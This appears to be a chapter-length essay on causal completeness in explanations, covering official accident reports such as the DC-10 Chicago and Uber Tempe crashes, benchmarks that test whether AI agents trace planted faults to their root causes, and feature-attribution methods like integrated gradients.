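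The investigators had described the missing cause in the body of the report. After losing the engine, the crew followed the airline's engine-failure procedure and slowed towards V2, a speed that is normally safe for climbing with one engine out. The aircraft began to roll at 159 knots, still 6 knots above V2. The pilots could not see the wing from the cockpit, and the instrument that should have shown the position of the slats was not working. The stick-shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, never came on. The pilots knew V2 was well above the aircraft's usual stall speed, so they had no reason to think the wing was stalling.

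Ladkin and Loer therefore added that the pilots kept flying below the left wing's raised stall speed. This also explains why the failed warnings belong in the chain. With a working stall warning, a crew this competent would probably have reacted at once, and the aircraft could still have flown.

Their corrected chain is a single line that puts the retracted slats and the failed warnings before the crew's choice of speed. A branching graph would be more accurate, because the retraction helped cause the stall but did not affect the choice of speed. The procedure called for that speed, so the crew would have flown at it even if the slats had stayed out.

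The sufficiency test also shows a gap in the correction. Failed warnings alone don't make a crew fly slowly. This crew flew slowly because of the airline's procedure, which Ladkin and Loer discuss in their text but leave out of the chain. An airline that read only the chain would have no reason to reconsider the procedure.

McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer of the DC-10, later published its own account of the accident to "set the record straight". The company said that the engine had separated because of a large crack caused by improper maintenance, that there was no problem with the slats, and that the accident did not result from any deficiency in the aircraft's design. Like the official statement, its account did not mention that the crew had flown below the raised stall speed. The company acknowledged changes to the stall warning system, but described them as additional backup for a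 system that already exceeded industry standards. Ladkin and Loer reply that the backup had not been enough, since the pilots had flown a controllable aircraft "by the book" into a stall, and that any industry standards the system exceeded were therefore too low.

They suggest that a complete official statement would have helped the public discussion. That is plausible, but McDonnell Douglas, as the manufacturer, had its own reasons to emphasise bad maintenance and might have written the same answers anyway. The omission also didn't stop the NTSB from sensibly recommending fully redundant stall and slat warnings on aircraft whose certification depends on pilots being able to control them with unmatched slats. The investigators evidently understood the missing step, but someone who had read only their statement of probable cause would have struggled to see why the warnings mattered so much.

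### Water and an earth bank at Warsaw

Ladkin and Loer found a similar problem in the report on a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed in a thunderstorm at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The aircraft was travelling faster than usual and touched down so lightly that its computer delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers, which help to slow it, by 9 seconds. The wheel brakes started working 4 seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

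The official list of causes omitted the position of the bank and the state of the runway surface, though both were in the report. Water on the runway had reduced the aircraft's deceleration by 30 per cent over the last 180 metres. The impact with the bank killed the pilot and started a fire. It also injured the passenger too badly for him to leave his seat, and he died from the fumes.

The Polish authorities were responsible for both the runway and the bank. The investigators recommended only that the authorities improve how they collected and distributed weather information, and that they describe the bank in the official guide to the country's airports. If the list of causes had included the bank, readers would have been more likely to ask why the bank had to be there.

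### A self-driving car and its human supervisor

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle controlled by the company's own automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's log and video of the operator, so we know far more about the last seconds before the collision than about the last seconds of the DC-10.

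| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "unknown object" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, which it soon expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, found that it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay before any braking |
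| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

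The NTSB named one probable cause: the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed contributing factors separately. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

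The NTSB did not draw a causal graph. We can build one from the facts it reported, but some answers to the counterfactual test will be our inferences, not NTSB findings.

| Change | Would the car still have hit her? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | Probably not, or less hard | NTSB finding |
| The system predicts the woman's path | Probably not | Inference, supported by a claim from Uber |
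| Volvo's own emergency braking is on | Probably not | Volvo's simulation |
| The woman crosses somewhere else | No | Inference |
| The system brakes as hard as its limits allow, 1.2 seconds before impact | Unclear, but less hard | Inference from the log |

The evidence for these answers varies in quality. To find out how far away the operator could have seen the woman, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague wearing similar clothes and holding a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet away. That may overstate how far the operator could have seen, because the officer was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. But the car was only about 350 feet from the woman when its sensors first detected her, which leaves a wide margin for error, and nothing blocked the operator's view.

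The claim about the software comes from Uber, which told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the woman and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber revised the system after the crash, so this doesn't show how well the new version would handle a situation its engineers had not yet seen.

The car, a modified Volvo, also had factory-installed emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this braking turned on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

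The operator's distraction passes the counterfactual test but not the sufficiency test, because it did not make a collision inevitable. She spent 34 per cent of her time in the moving car looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. It happened on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and the car didn't hit anyone.

A poor safety culture can't be sufficient either. Ladkin (2005) makes the general point in *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident*, which discusses a signaller near Sydney who let a train enter an occupied section of track. Another analyst had attributed his mistake to the lack of a board showing where the trains were, his poor awareness of risk, and a culture that put punctuality first. All three conditions were permanent, and Ladkin argues that if they had been enough, the signaller would have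 been making mistakes constantly. The mistake also needed a trigger, which in this case was the driver's call asking for permission to proceed.

In Tempe, a set of causes that comes much closer to being sufficient is:

- system drops her earlier positions whenever it reclassifies her → system doesn't predict her path
- system doesn't predict her path + Volvo's braking is off → car doesn't brake in time
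- woman walks into the car's path + car doesn't brake in time + operator is looking down → collision

The NTSB established each of these facts, but their arrangement as causes is an inference. The official statement leaves out one of the causes, an omission like the one in the Chicago report. It goes straight from poor risk assessment to the crash, and neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors mention that the system failed to predict where the woman was going. As in Chicago, the missing step appears elsewhere in the report, including in the list of findings.

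The NTSB's choice is defensible because this was an experimental system that everyone expected to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. The agency could treat the software's failure as a normal condition and look for what had gone wrong with the safeguards. But someone who read only the official statement would not learn that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, or that the software had discarded her earlier positions, which an engineer could fix. Uber later changed the software to keep these positions.

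Whether the system's late response to the emergency was a cause depends on how we state the outcome. When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. We can't be sure that this design made a difference to whether the car hit the woman, but it was clearly a cause of the car hitting her at 39 mph. We can't tell from the log whether she would have survived a slower impact.

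### Do different analysts produce the same graph?

Ladkin and his colleagues call the method objective because different people using it should reach roughly the same conclusions. Most of the evidence that they do comes from Ladkin himself.

In *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, Ladkin (2005) compared graphs by two students who had never used the method. Both students worked from a newspaper article about an American air controller in Afghanistan. The controller had changed the battery in his satellite positioning device without realising that it would restart showing his own location. He sent those coordinates to a bomber, which bombed his own side.

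One student's graph had 18 factors and the other's had 19. Twelve factors were plainly the same in both. Ladkin then standardised the wording, merged factors that meant the same thing, corrected some mistakes, and deleted factors that appeared in only one graph because the students had stopped asking why at different points. After these changes, the graphs were nearly identical.

The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. There were only two students, they were taking the same course, and the article they read had already explained most of the causes. Ladkin's editing also removed much of the disagreement. For example, only one student had included the stress the soldiers were under. Ladkin even deleted a factor that both students had found, the bomber crew's failure to check the coordinates.

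Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a graph is correct. Ladkin judged that both graphs were wrong at the point where they differed most. One student had drawn an arrow from the soldiers' ignorance of the device to the position it calculated, but the device would have calculated the same position however well they understood it. Their ignorance explains why they sent the result to the bomber.

Ladkin's study of the Glenbrook accident compares his own graph with one that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins made using a different method, called an AcciMap. After Ladkin reduced both graphs to the 18 factors they shared, his had 27 links and Hopkins's had 24. Twenty links appeared in both graphs, which Ladkin reports as 74 per cent of his links and 83 per cent of Hopkins's. Those 20 are 65 per cent of the 31 different links in the two graphs combined. Even 65 per cent probably overstates how well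 two independent analysts would agree, because Ladkin took his facts from Hopkins's book and adopted most of its cultural causes.

He attributes the remaining differences to judgement rather than simple mistakes, and points out that they could lead people to take different precautions. Hopkins blamed the signal failure on a culture that was blind to risk. Ladkin thought the more likely cause was the government's decision to split up the state railway, because one organisation now paid to maintain the signals while another benefited from them. A railway that accepted Hopkins's explanation might retrain its staff, while one that accepted Ladkin's might change who pays for maintenance.

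Analysts can also choose different stopping points, and the method has no rule for choosing one. Ladkin writes that accident researchers in general have no consensus on where to stop, and that the most notorious rule is to stop as soon as you find a pilot's error.

### Facts that nobody found

An analyst can find some missing links by checking patiently. In the textbook's analysis of the Warsaw crash, the graph at first had no arrow from the carbon monoxide in the cabin to the passenger's carbon monoxide poisoning. Checking every possible pair among 16 factors would have caught this, but it requires 240 separate judgements. As a shortcut, the textbook suggests comparing all the factors that mention the same thing, such as carbon monoxide.

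Analysts can also check a finished graph with a formal proof procedure, though RVS, the Bielefeld research group behind the method, says most users don't feel the need for it. A successful proof establishes only that the graph is correct and complete relative to the facts used to build it.

The sufficiency test doesn't check whether those facts are right. The Uber operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, and that just before the crash she had been looking at the tablet she used to interact with the driving system. That explanation would do just as well in the test, since looking at the tablet would also have taken her eyes off the road. Investigators had reason to reject it because streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it near the time of the crash.

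Finding facts that nobody has thought to look for is harder. Ladkin and Loer concede that pure logic can't rule out even an absurd cause, such as little green men playing with matches inside a fuel tank. They suggest working out how the system would normally have behaved, finding the first important point where events departed from this, and looking for a cause there. This helps when investigators know that something needs explaining. When an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its flight recorder showed that it had turned left for 90 seconds. Nobody could explain the turn until months later, when investigators decoded the memory of a navigation computer found undamaged in the wreckage. If the computer had been destroyed, they would still have known that part of the explanation was missing.

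The new facts from Cali only added to the existing graph, but a discovery can also overturn an assumption. The cockpit voice recorder from a Lauda Air jet that crashed in Thailand contained evidence that a thrust reverser had deployed in flight. A safety interlock was supposed to make this impossible. Investigators later found a way the interlock could fail. Until then, an analyst who trusted the interlock would have ruled out what became the likely scenario in the accident report.

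Ladkin and Loer's examples show that official explanations sometimes omit causes that the investigators knew about. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because Ladkin and Loer chose which accidents to analyse. We also can't infer how many causes the investigators never found. To measure that, someone has to know the full set of causes before the investigation starts.

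## Planted faults: testing whether an AI traces a failure to its source

In fault injection, software engineers break one part of a working system on purpose and record what goes wrong elsewhere. Because they caused the failure, they know its source before anyone investigates it. Researchers now use this method to test AI agents, which in this field are language models that can query a system, read the results and decide what to look at next.

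The agent sees a symptom and has to find its cause. Because the experimenter planted the fault, she knows the cause and can usually work out how its effects spread. She can therefore score the agent separately on the cause it names and on the path it gives from that cause to the symptom. Unlike an accident investigator, she can also observe the same system running without the fault.

Engineers use "root cause" for the component where the fault started. Under the working definition, the symptom is the outcome and the planted fault is the stopping point.

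### A wrong revenue figure

Companies often keep their data in a series of tables, each calculated from earlier ones. A mistake in an early table can pass through all the later ones without producing an error message. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests whether agents can trace such mistakes, and more obvious failures, back to their source.

The test uses 83 working environments drawn from sources that include public test databases, data projects and incidents found in public code repositories. Software turns each environment into a graph whose nodes include tables, columns, queries, tests and logs, and whose arrows show how they are related. For most tasks, the software then introduces one of 21 kinds of fault, such as renaming a column that later tables use or adding duplicate records, and runs the system again to produce the symptom. Because the software has a record of the change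 and the dependencies, it can work out the correct cause and the evidence for it without human annotators.

In their worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million. No test has failed. The fault is in the table of exchange rates, where a shift of one day in the dates makes the system use the previous day's rates. The error spreads like this:

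- exchange rates → payments converted to dollars → revenue table → dashboard figure

The experimenters also planted two false leads: a harmless view of the payments data and a note in the issue tracker that blames the dashboard's own query.

The accepted evidence path consists of the first three items in the chain. Kwok and colleagues measure how much of it an agent looked at, which they call evidence recall:

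ER(T) = |V(T) ∩ π*| / |π*|

Here T is the agent's investigation, V(T) is the set of objects the agent opened during it, and π* is the accepted path. Evidence recall is the fraction of objects on the accepted path that the agent opened.

Two agents investigate the incorrect revenue figure, and both correctly name the table of exchange rates as the source. The first inspects the rates and the payments and traces the dependencies between the tables, which gives it a recall of 1. The second reads only the dashboard figure and the build log, then guesses. Kwok and colleagues report its recall as 1/3, but the formula would give 0 for the agent as described, because neither of the things it read is on the accepted path. They call its answer a lucky guess, since they count a correct answer as supported only if its recall is at least 0.5, and both values fall below that.

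This threshold is lenient. An agent that opened the rates and the payments but never the revenue table would pass with a recall of 2/3, although it had skipped a step. An answer can therefore count as supported even when its explanation is causally incomplete.

### Right answers without support

Kwok and colleagues ranked seven commercial models on 64 tasks, with two attempts at each. On average, the models named the correct cause 48 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of their correct answers were unsupported.

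| Model | Correct cause (%) | Correct and supported (%) | Unsupported share of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2 | 39.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4 | 34.4 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 16.4 | 16.0 |

The most accurate model found more than three times as many causes as the least accurate one, but nearly the same share of each model's correct answers was unsupported. Examining the relevant evidence also did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average evidence recall of 0.84, slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.82, but still named the wrong cause in four out of five runs.

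All 75 lucky guesses came from the 326 correct diagnoses in which something had visibly failed, such as a test or a build. In the other 105, a figure was wrong but nothing had raised an error, and the agents had always opened at least half of the path. The exchange-rate example illustrates a lucky guess, but it is a silent failure like these 105, and the ranking found no lucky guesses among them.

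Error messages probably explain much of this. When an experimenter renames a column, the next table to use it fails with a message that includes the column's name. In a pilot study with such faults, GPT-5 named the right cause every time, but it opened only 37 per cent of the path on average, and 92 per cent of its runs were lucky guesses. Replacing the precise symptom with a vague one reduced both its accuracy and its lucky guesses.

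Calling these answers guesses seems harsh, because an error message that names the faulty column is good evidence, and an experienced engineer might reasonably go straight to that column. The scoring gives no credit for the message because it is part of the symptom and not of the accepted path. But the engineer would normally inspect the column before telling anyone to change it. An agent that doesn't check may be right about a renamed column and wrong the next time, when the message names a table that only received bad data from elsewhere.

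Agents also ignored evidence that would have helped them. In one run, GPT-5 identified the type of fault but placed it in the wrong table. The workspace contained an incident report with the line "the link to account is not populated", but GPT-5 never opened it.

Kwok and colleagues then asked whether training could make agents investigate more carefully. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded evidence recall when the model's answer was correct. On a separate batch of about 500 tasks, its accuracy rose from 29.2 to 36.7 per cent, and the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 83.7 to 94.6 per cent. Training the same model to imitate correct evidence paths lowered its accuracy to 17.1 per cent and left more than half of its correct answers unsupported.

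The rise in the supported share is unsurprising because the training rewarded it. The rise in accuracy is more interesting, but the main comparison didn't include a model trained the same way with a reward for correct answers alone, so we can't tell how much the evidence reward contributed. The gains were also much smaller in the main ranking, where a related training procedure raised the accuracy of a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 58.6 to 60.6 per cent and barely changed its unsupported share.

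### Opening a table and relying on it

The ranking covers only 13 of the 83 environments and nine of the 21 kinds of fault, so the 48 per cent is not an average over all of DataTrace. The measure also has two deeper problems.

Each task has only one accepted path, although there may be several good ways to establish the same cause. Kwok and colleagues found that in seven of the 64 tasks, an agent could follow one of the shortest routes from symptom to cause and still fall below the threshold. Some careful diagnoses may therefore count as lucky guesses.

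Evidence recall also records what an agent opened, which may not be what its answer depended on. An agent could suspect the exchange rates from the start, routinely open the payments and revenue tables, and score 1 even if it would have given the same answer without them. To find out whether the tables mattered, an experimenter would have to intervene, for example by hiding the payments table and checking whether the answer changed. Kwok and colleagues have tried this only in a small pilot. Separate measures penalise an agent for opening everything available, but these too depend on what it opened.

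The agent's recall comes from a log of its actions, so its written explanation could still be only "the exchange rates are out of date". A reader in the finance department would not learn from this which other figures were wrong. To test the explanation itself, researchers have to ask the agent for the whole path and compare it with the real one.

### Comparing the stated path with the real one

Several research groups plant faults in systems built from microservices. An online shop, for example, may consist of dozens of small programs, or services, that handle tasks such as payments, stock and recommendations and call one another over a network. When one fails, others that depend on it may slow down or fail too. Engineers investigate with logs, performance measurements and traces, which record the calls each customer request set off.

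The first version of the OpenRCA benchmark tested only whether a model could find the cause of a failure, not whether it understood how the fault had spread. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 335 failures, of which the best model solved 11.34 per cent. Newer models do better, and LLM Stats lists a self-reported score of 34.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added the missing paths from fault to symptom for 500 failures. Working backwards from a symptom is difficult because many different faults can make the same page load slowly. The researchers knew which fault the experimenters had planted, so they worked forwards from it, verifying each step from cause to effect until they reached the symptom.

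They then tested 11 leading models, which named at least one true root-cause service in 76.0 per cent of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5 per cent. If both figures are shares of all cases, as the wording suggests, roughly one in five correct identifications lacked a verified path. That is close to DataTrace's 18 per cent, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because the two benchmarks measure different things.

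Another result matters more for joint sufficiency. The models named the exact set of root causes in only 20.7 per cent of cases. In the rest, they left out a true cause, added a false one, or both. An engineer whose list includes a false cause may repair the wrong service first, and one whose list is incomplete may repair the right service and find that the shop is still slow.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined the errors in these paths more closely. They collected 5,000 diagnoses by nine agent designs of 500 planted failures in a test system for booking train tickets. One annotator reconstructed each fault's path with software, and two reviewers checked it. After each investigation, the agent had to state a root cause and draw a graph of how the fault had spread.

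Lu and colleagues scored these graphs twice, once for the services and once for the links between them. Both scores use the same formula, here for the links:

Link score = 2 × (links in both graphs) / (links in the agent's graph + links in the correct graph)

The exchange-rate chain shows why the two scores can differ. Suppose an agent leaves out the revenue table and draws an arrow straight from payments to the dashboard. All three objects it names are in the true chain, which has four, so it scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86, for objects. But the omission replaces two correct links with a false one. Only one of the agent's two links is in the true chain, which has three, so it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.4, for links.

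Even when the agents named the right cause, their links were much less accurate than their lists of services:

| Agent design and model | Correct cause (%) | Service score when correct | Link score when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen3.5 Plus | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5 Plus | 79.6 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5 Plus | 79.2 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

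The last two rows differ only in the model. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised the share of correct causes by almost 11 percentage points but hardly changed the accuracy of the paths that came with them. So a company that chose its tool by the share of correct causes could get one that finds the right cause more often but doesn't explain it more completely. The link score also penalizes invented links, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that a third of each path was missing.

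Agents have particular trouble with the direction of the links between services. If the shop's front page calls the recommendation service and waits for an answer, a delay in the service spreads back to the page, in the opposite direction to the request. Lu and colleagues examined ThinkDepth.ai's wrong diagnoses and found that the agent had misread signals of this kind, which can reverse the direction of the fault in its diagnosis, in 86 per cent of failures with Sonnet and 62 per cent with Qwen. In more than half of the failures with each model, it had claimed a link between two services without testing it.

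They used these findings to design a set of prompts and tools that make an agent check its own work. These increased the share of correct causes by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark they tried. In the 12 combinations for which they report changes in the paths, the median gain in link score was 0.10. Agents left fewer links untested, but they misread the signals about as often as before.

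OpenRCA 2.0 and *Beyond Fault Localization* share several researchers, who may share assumptions about how to draw a correct path. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker support than agreement between two unrelated studies would be.

### When a path is merely possible

Every dependency in a path can be real even if the path starts in the wrong place. If an agent wrongly blamed the payments table for the incorrect revenue figure, it could still truthfully say that the revenue table depends on payments and that the dashboard depends on the revenue table. A reader who checked each dependency would find no mistake.

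This limits what we can conclude from one of the largest studies of the subject. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models. To focus on reasoning, they gave the models ready-made alerts instead of raw measurements, along with a graph of how the system's components connect. Each failure had a single fault. The models had to rank possible causes by likelihood and, for each one, give the type of fault, a path through the graph and a justification. They either answered at once, investigated step by step with tools, or made a plan and then carried it out.

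A path through that graph is one the fault could have taken, because the graph shows which connections exist in the system, not which ones carried this fault. An AI can therefore trace a valid path and still get the diagnosis wrong. The results summarized in the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* are consistent with this. Letting a model use tools could make its paths more accurate, but diagnosis remained difficult, and as the workflow became more complicated, some models, especially smaller ones, did worse than guessing.

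Riddell and colleagues also used another language model to label 16 types of fault in the reasoning, and checked its labels against human judgements. Three types were most pronounced in smaller models that worked in steps: keeping a belief after finding evidence against it, treating made-up tool results as real, and repeating themselves without making progress.

All six models are older than today's leading ones, so the error rates are probably out of date, though the types of error may persist in newer models. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) analyzed five models on the original OpenRCA tasks and found that the most common failures occurred in both weaker and stronger models, and that better prompts alone did not remove them.

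### Stopping at a symptom

*Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 cases in which a simple agent failed to identify the cause of a planted fault. In 57 of them, the agent stopped investigating before reaching the cause. It found a real symptom, such as a failing service or an error code, and offered that as the explanation.

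Such a diagnosis can be correct but still not trace the failure to its source. An engineer who relies on it may restart the failing service and see it fail again a few minutes later.

In the other 43 cases, the agent had come across evidence of the true cause. It left the cause out of its answer in eight of them and ranked it below something else in 35. In one of these failures, a customer request took 48,276 milliseconds. The trace showed that the front page had spent 48,213 of those milliseconds waiting for the recommendation service, which had recorded only 2 milliseconds of work. The time was therefore lost in the network between the page and the service, where the experimenters had made the system drop data.

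The agent blamed the product catalogue, which had answered every call within 10 milliseconds, and ranked the true source of the failure seventh. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text the agent had accumulated. The catalogue appeared eight times in the trace, so it produced far more measurements than the recommendation service, and the agent missed the two decisive numbers among them. This explanation is plausible for this one case, but nobody tested it by removing the surplus measurements and running the agent again.

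If agents stop too early, making them continue should help. Zhang and colleagues forced their agent to work for a fixed number of rounds and found that its accuracy improved as that number increased. In Lu and colleagues' study, the agents that investigated step by step took more rounds over their wrong diagnoses than over their correct ones, by up to 11.4 rounds on average. The two results are compatible. Difficult cases probably take longer and go wrong more often, so long investigations can end in more errors even if stopping them sooner would have produced more errors still. Zhang and colleagues' result is better evidence about the effect of extra time because only they set the number of rounds themselves.

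Zhang and colleagues also built RCLAgent to correct both kinds of failure. It assigns a separate agent to each step of the trace, so that no single agent has to keep track of everything. In their tests it beat the next best method by about 7.5 per cent. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, which used different failures, it found the correct cause 53.4 per cent of the time, while the best general-purpose agents using the same model reached almost 80 per cent. The comparison doesn't show why RCLAgent did worse, but it is a reason to be careful with remedies that only their inventors have tested.

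Longer chains are generally harder. Claude Code with Qwen found 89.5 per cent of the causes two steps away from the symptom, but 57.1 per cent of those five steps away. However, ThinkDepth.ai with Sonnet still found 85.7 per cent at five steps.

### Commercial tools and real incidents

Much of the published evidence about diagnosis in industry comes from companies that sell monitoring or diagnosis tools. *Blast Radius Bench* (2026), from the monitoring software company Edge Delta, asks other companies' models to reconstruct the chain of a cascading failure. In the October 2026 results, the highest pass rate among 34 models was 65 per cent. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 0.726, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini was not far behind with 0.626. Small differences in the ranking mean little, because there are only 17 scenarios and each model appears to have attempted them three times. Still, the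 pass rates suggest that even the newest models often fail to reconstruct the chain.

*The hard part of AI root cause analysis is no longer the model*, from the rival vendor Coroot, is more optimistic. Coroot slowed down the network connection to a database, gave 11 models the same information about the result, and asked each for the root cause, the chain of cause and effect, and a fix. But Coroot's own software had already traced the path, and the information included a record that the experiment had started just when the problems began, which a real incident wouldn't have. This is a fair test of whether a model can recognise a chain among misleading details, but not of whether it could have found the chain itself.

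Traversal, which sells an AI diagnosis tool, argues in *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* that benchmarks largely don't measure the hardest parts of the job, including causation and the scale of real systems. The company has an obvious interest in saying that public scores are a poor guide to products like its own, but independent researchers have made related criticisms. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that older benchmarks were so simple that they may have made diagnosis methods look better than they were. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems and warn engineers not to treat the method with the best overall score as a recommendation for their own system.

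Planted faults differ from real incidents most clearly in the number of causes. Each DataTrace task has one fault, and Riddell and colleagues also used one per failure. Zhang and colleagues assume that every failure has a single root cause, and the cases that Lu and colleagues studied have one or two. The Tempe crash, by contrast, happened only because several causes combined. If someone turned it into a planted-fault task, the answer key might list only the software fault, and an agent that named that fault would get full marks for an explanation that fails the causal sufficiency test.

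A planted fault often does no visible harm unless something else is also true, for example that enough customers are using the broken service. The train-ticket benchmark that Lu and colleagues used began with 9,152 planted faults and ended with 1,430 validated failures, or about 16 per cent, though its creators may have discarded some of the others for unrelated reasons. In the exchange-rate case, the error reached the dashboard partly because no test compared the dates of the rates with the dates of the payments. Fault injection is good at identifying what changed, but its answer key leaves out conditions that were already there, such as the missing test.

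DataTrace partly addresses this by including real incidents. It takes them from fixes in public code repositories, after checking that the symptom is present before each fix and absent afterwards. Three models ranked in the same order on planted and real faults, although the mix of faults was different. Planted faults may therefore be adequate for deciding which model is better but give a poor estimate of how often it will be right in real use.

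Researchers could plant two faults that cause a failure only in combination and require the agent to find both. Among these benchmarks, the count of exact sets in OpenRCA 2.0 comes closest to such a test, and it produced by far the lowest score that Fang and colleagues report. Such a test still wouldn't show whether the agent can explain how the faults arose, because the experimenter planted them. A company whose revenue figure is wrong will want to know who shifted the dates and why nobody noticed.

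## Measurements on the model: feature scores and internal circuits

Many AI models can state reasons for their output in words, but researchers can also compute an explanation from the model itself by rerunning it and changing its parts. Several methods for doing this include a measure of "completeness". The word means something different in each, and none of the meanings quite matches causal completeness.

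### Scores that add up

One common kind of explanation gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. The invented sepsis tool has these scores built in, with 40 points for the vital signs and 25 for the antibiotic order. A neural network doesn't, so someone has to calculate them.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients. It compares the actual input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and measures at each point how fast the model's output f changes with each input. An input's score is its average rate of change along the line, multiplied by the distance that input has moved:

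IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores satisfy what Sundararajan and colleagues call the completeness axiom:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline. If a model sets insurance premiums, for example, the scores for a customer add up to that customer's premium minus the baseline premium.

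But they may not show how the causes combine. For example, the function x₁x₂ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, while x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is 1 if at least one input is 1. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so that x₁ and x₂ both equal α along the line. The first function changes with x₁ at a rate of x₂, or α, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The second changes at a rate of 1 − x₂, or 1 − α, which also averages 0.5. The same holds for x₂.

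| | x₁x₂ (both needed) | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (either enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Remove x₁ from (1, 1) | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 1 |
| Add x₁ to (0, 0) | Output stays at 0 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

The scores account for the whole output in both cases, but removing one input changes the output only in the first. The two functions match the two versions of Halpern and Pearl's forest fire. The sepsis tool behaves like the first function, because the warning needs both the vital signs and the order. If the hospital lowered the threshold from 60 points to 20, either would be enough, as in the second function. A doctor who saw a score of 0.5 for each input couldn't tell whether the warning would have appeared without her own order.

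Other scoring methods have the same problem. The two inputs play identical roles in each function, so any method that treats them alike and makes the scores add up to 1 must give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

Many different sets of scores can add up to the same total. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the output is the smaller of the two, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". The scores also depend on what the function does between the values that occur in practice. The function x₁x₂² gives the same output as x₁x₂ whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, but its scores at (1, 1) are 1/3 and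 2/3 instead of 1/2 each. An antibiotic order is either in the record or not, so nobody could tell from patients' warnings which function the tool was using.

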